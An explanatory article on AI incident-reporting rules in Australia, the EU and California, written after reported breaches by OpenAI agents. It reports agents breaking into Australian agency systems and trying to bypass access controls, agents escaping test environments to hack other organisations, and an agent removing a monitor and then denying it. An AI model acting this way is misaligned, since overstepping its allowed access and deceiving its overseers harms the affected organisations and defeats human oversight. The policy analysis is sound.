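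Australia now plans to fill the gap. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. The recommendation the government accepted, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that it should "consider" time-bound reporting of events including "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) goes further and presents mandatory reporting as settled.

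"Misaligned behaviour" could cover a wide range of actions. OpenAI's statement describes what its agents did at four Australian agencies, and only one case is a clear break-in.

| Agency | What the agents did | Did they get past a barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands and took internal files and credentials | Yes |
| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics | Unclear |
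| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Used credentials supplied by a public map tool and received settings and logs | Unclear |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Downloaded apparently public data and tried to bypass access controls | No, the attempts failed |

A rule that required reports only of serious harm might cover none of these incidents, whereas one that required reports of misaligned behaviour would plausibly cover all four, including the failed attempts. Those attempts were an early sign of what the agent would do next, but only someone monitoring it live could have used them to stop it before it reached Medicare.

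### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or sorts emergency patients, and another for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. Both use the same definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
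- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list includes only things that have already gone wrong. A near miss doesn't qualify, however alarming, and neither does a jump in a system's capabilities.

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authorities as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. The Act also sets final deadlines, which run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. For general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, the Act requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no specific deadlines. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic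 have signed, sets them.

| Outcome | High-risk system, under the Act | General-purpose model, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm on the list | 15 days | 15 days |

The Act lets a provider file an incomplete report first and finish it later, which addresses Kwon's reason for waiting. If the code's five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach, the first report would have been due around 17 August, but it arrived on 10 September. The breach may not have been "serious" enough for that limit to apply, since Albanese himself called its direct effects minor.

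Organisations that use high-risk systems must monitor them according to the systems' instructions. If they have reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, a hospital would have to stop using its triage software if it had reason to suspect that the software had begun to rank chest pain too low.

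But if a broken data feed made the same software flag fewer patients as urgent, the wards would look calmer and waiting times might fall. The hospital would have no duty to suspend the system until someone recognised the apparent gain as a danger. The Act does require providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, whether it improves or worsens, but the duties to stop and report cover only dangers and harms.

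The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that year moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

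### California's narrower definition

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

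Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents. They include theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law reserves for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

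The remaining item, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Astra agent that removed a program's monitor in October 2026 and then denied it nearly fits this description. But the denial came after the removal, and OpenAI could argue that one missing monitor on an internal coding job did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. California exempts these reports from its public records law, so outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

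The Medicare breach seems to fall outside the definition. Nobody died, no catastrophe occurred, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. California's 15-day deadline would therefore not have started.

### When a model becomes more capable

Neither law's definition of an incident includes an unexplained gain in capability. Suppose a model can exploit 2% of a set of software flaws one month and 40% the next, and nobody knows why. Unless someone uses the model in an attack, its developer has no incident to report to the EU or California.

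Both laws also address capability separately from incidents. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. The threshold uses training computation as a proxy for capability, and a model passes it only once, so a later gain in capability doesn't require another notification.

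The code of practice goes further and requires its signatories to assess a model's systemic risks before release and explain to the Commission why they consider those risks acceptable. If they later have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation, they must assess the model again and update their report. The code's examples include near misses and material changes in the model's capabilities, such as those caused by more training or new tools. Between full assessments, signatories must run lighter tests at points they have set in advance, based on time, computing power or stage of development.

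So the code requires fresh evaluation after some capability gains. The jump in hacking from 2% to 40% would almost certainly qualify, even though its cause was unknown, because the code's list contains only examples. A sudden ten-point rise in a customer-service model's accuracy would not qualify unless it affected a systemic risk. The developer also decides whether the old explanation still holds, and may not think to check if it believes the model has simply improved.

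California has a similar arrangement for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state a summary, by default every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A sudden capability gain could therefore appear in a scheduled summary, up to three months later, without counting as an incident.

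### The decision to hold back Claude Mythos

In the best-known release decision based on capability, Anthropic restricted a model more than its own policy required. It announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to a limited group of organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, so that they could find and repair flaws before models with similar abilities became common.

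Anthropic's reason was the size of the improvement. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically for this and attributed the ability to general progress in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The company added in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, did not require it to withhold the model.

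Here a developer clearly treated a very good score as a reason for caution. OpenAI responded similarly to Astra's "Critical" hacking assessment in August, though its written policy required it to. Neither case shows how a developer would respond to a surprising gain on an ordinary measure, such as accuracy on customer questions.

Anthropic may also have had commercial motives, since announcing a model too powerful to release is good publicity. But it gave up sales of the model to most of its customers, and the organisations that got access could check its claims against their own software.

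### Harm as the trigger, or something wider

Lawmakers have good reasons to tie reporting to harm. A company usually knows whether someone has died or a power station has stopped, so it can tell when the deadline begins, and a court can tell whether the company met it. "Misaligned behaviour" is a much vaguer trigger for reporting. Coding agents often misread instructions, and a developer that feared penalties might report every instance.

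Too many reports can hide the serious ones. Suppose a regulator has time to investigate 50 reports a month. Under a harm-based rule, it receives 10 reports, of which 5 reveal a serious fault, and it finds all 5. Under a rule that covers all misaligned behaviour, it receives 1,000 reports, of which 20 reveal a serious fault. If it picks 50 at random, it will find only 1 of the 20 on average. It would have to investigate 250 to find 5 on average.

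A wider rule works better if the reports are easy to sort. The regulator could require companies to mark each case where an agent got past an access control or reached a system outside its task. Suppose companies marked 100 of the 1,000 reports, and those 100 contained 15 of the 20 serious faults. Investigating 50 of the marked reports at random would then find seven or eight. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that lawmakers should choose a specific event as the trigger, not just a broad one. "Unauthorised access to someone else's system" is about as clear a trigger as "death", and it would have covered the Medicare breach.

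The main argument for a wider trigger is that harm comes late and depends partly on luck. The Medicare agent happened to be looking for spending figures in a portal that held aggregate statistics. If it had been as persistent in a system that held patients' files, it might have exposed them. Requiring a report only after such harm means treating the earlier break-in much as people in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments treated near misses. It also gives a developer no legal reason to warn a victim that hasn't noticed anything.

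Even a broader reporting requirement depends on developers searching for incidents. Most reporting deadlines begin when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its old records faces no deadline for the incidents it would have found there. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide, and it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models search about 50 petabytes of data. Few companies would spend that much voluntarily, and a law that penalised late reports without requiring a search would discourage searching. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They have already done much of the searching, so such a rule would probably burden them less than it would their competitors.

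The same Australian review suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that doesn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. It is reasonable to make harm the test for a crime but require reports of a broader range of events, because a needless report does far less damage than a wrongful conviction.

### The Commission's planned investigations

European regulators may soon test how far the existing duties extend. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

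The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had already asked both companies how they test and contain their models, and that some lawyers thought the law did not cover such testing. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. That exclusion fits the unreleased research model that OpenAI blamed for most of the Hugging Face break-in.

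One reply is that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents reached real computers. However, an accidental escape from a closed test fits poorly with the Act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system complies with the law.

The stronger reply applies to models that a company intends to sell. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a general-purpose model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the code of practice calls for developers to manage risks throughout that life. On this reading, a developer that runs a future product for months before release is responsible for having safeguards during that time. The argument is much weaker for a model that stays in the laboratory.

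If the lawyers are right about the exemption, the Commission could still question the companies about their released models, but it would have far less power over experimental models like the one that broke into the Medicare portal. OpenAI was running that model with fewer safeguards than the products it sells.
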